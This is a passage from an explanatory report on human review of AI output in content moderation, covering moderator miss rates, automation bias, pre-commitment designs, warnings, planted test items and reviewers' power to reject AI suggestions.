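Gemini missed slightly less than human reviewers did but raised many more false alarms, and it cost $56 compared with $974 for human review. The comparison favours the human reviewers, because a senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their work. If the reviewer and the colleague both overlooked something, an AI that spotted it would be marked wrong. The researchers work for Zefr, which sells this kind of screening. Newer models may do better.

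Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports much worse results for human reviewers. In early tests, Meta's AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If both checked the same material, the reviewers must have missed more than half of the solicitation, because the AI could have caught at most all of it. Meta doesn't publish the underlying numbers or describe the comparison, and it has an interest in showing that AI can take over this work.

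Some harmful content gets past human moderators and software combined. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) classified 2.7% of a random sample of posts on Bluesky, a social network that uses both, as unsafe. This figure is not a miss rate, because calculating one would also require the number of unsafe posts that Bluesky had caught. Many of the unsafe posts in the sample may also never have reached a human moderator.

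Miss rates in everyday work may also be higher than the low rates in the table. More than half of the videos in Levi and colleagues' test contained something the reviewers were looking for, and people miss more when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Airport screeners and radiologists show the same effect. Recognising a slur is a different task from spotting a gun in a suitcase, but a moderator who has seen 300 harmless posts in a row may well stop expecting a harmful one.

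A filter can partly offset this by concentrating the harmful items, as it did in the earlier example of a million conversations.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Making people think before they see or accept an AI's answer can reduce automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of doing this in an experiment with 199 people. Participants who were made to think accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who received the AI's answer with an explanation, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort.

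Later evidence is mixed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that these designs also make people less likely to follow correct advice, which can cancel the gain. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs did not reduce bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Giving a verdict before seeing the AI's doesn't always stop reviewers from changing it either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, they changed their estimate to one on the AI's side of an important threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected mistakes and 38 made correct judgements wrong. Recording the first verdict at least lets a supervisor count such changes and see whether the AI is helping.

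A simpler option for generated pictures is to hide the filter's score from the reviewer and hold back any picture that either of them rejects. If the filter and the reviewer each miss 20% of harmful pictures, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the reviewer always defers to the filter, 20% get through. Holding back every picture that either rejects also blocks more harmless ones, and the gain is smaller when the filter and the reviewer tend to miss the same harmful pictures.

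Warnings are easier to provide but offer limited protection. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave volunteers a simulated medical task with a biased AI. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. Even with a warning, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked without it.

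Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a more specific warning, a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. In a simulated parole task, 48 people showed less sex and ethnic bias with the chart than when they decided alone. But the researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations between groups, and adding the chart to those recommendations improved fairness only marginally. The result is encouraging but doesn't show that a chart would protect people from a strongly biased system.

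### Planting known harmful items

Airports already test their screeners with fake threats. Software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, notifies screeners when they have found it, and records how often they do. Screeners who score too low have to take extra training.

Planted items may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a T and gave feedback on them, the students missed fewer of the real targets and did not raise more false alarms. The extra displays appear to have worked by making targets seem more common.

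Planting mostly helped reviewers find targets that resembled the planted ones. If a company plants only pictures of guns, its reviewers may get better at spotting guns but no better at spotting demeaning pictures of disabled people. There is also evidence against planting as a way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting was no more sensitive than having two people check each scan. However, a second reviewer roughly doubles the cost.

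Planting pictures is more clearly useful for measuring miss rates. If a reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted pictures, the true miss rate for such pictures is probably between 12% and 28%. To test whether anyone notices a pattern, the company would have to plant a skewed set, such as 20 pictures of male scientists spread over a month. The company should also tell reviewers that it plants pictures, so they don't think the practice is a trap.

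### Workload and the power to reject

There is little evidence that limiting reviewers' workload would help. In the pathology experiment, experts gave up a correct view for wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer missed fewer errors in the fuller analysis but raised more false alarms. This doesn't prove that extra time helped, because careful people may work more slowly.

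Giving reviewers more time per item may not solve the problem of rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a forced delay before each answer did not remove the problem. None of these experiments followed reviewers through a full shift, so they can't show how long a moderator should work before stopping.

None of these experiments compared reviewers who could reject an item with reviewers who couldn't. The closest evidence comes from the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where participants were free to ignore the AI and often did, partly to follow their own preferences. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They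 also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

An editor with the authority to block a picture may still let it through if the employer seems to care mainly about the deadline. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends setting rules for overriding an AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Supervisors should check rejections as well as approvals, since reviewers can use either to favour people like themselves.

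The emissions experiment suggests that rejecting AI output should be as easy as approving it. A publisher could test this by letting half of its reviewers reject a picture with one click, asking the other half to find a replacement for each picture they reject, and comparing how many planted pictures each group rejects.
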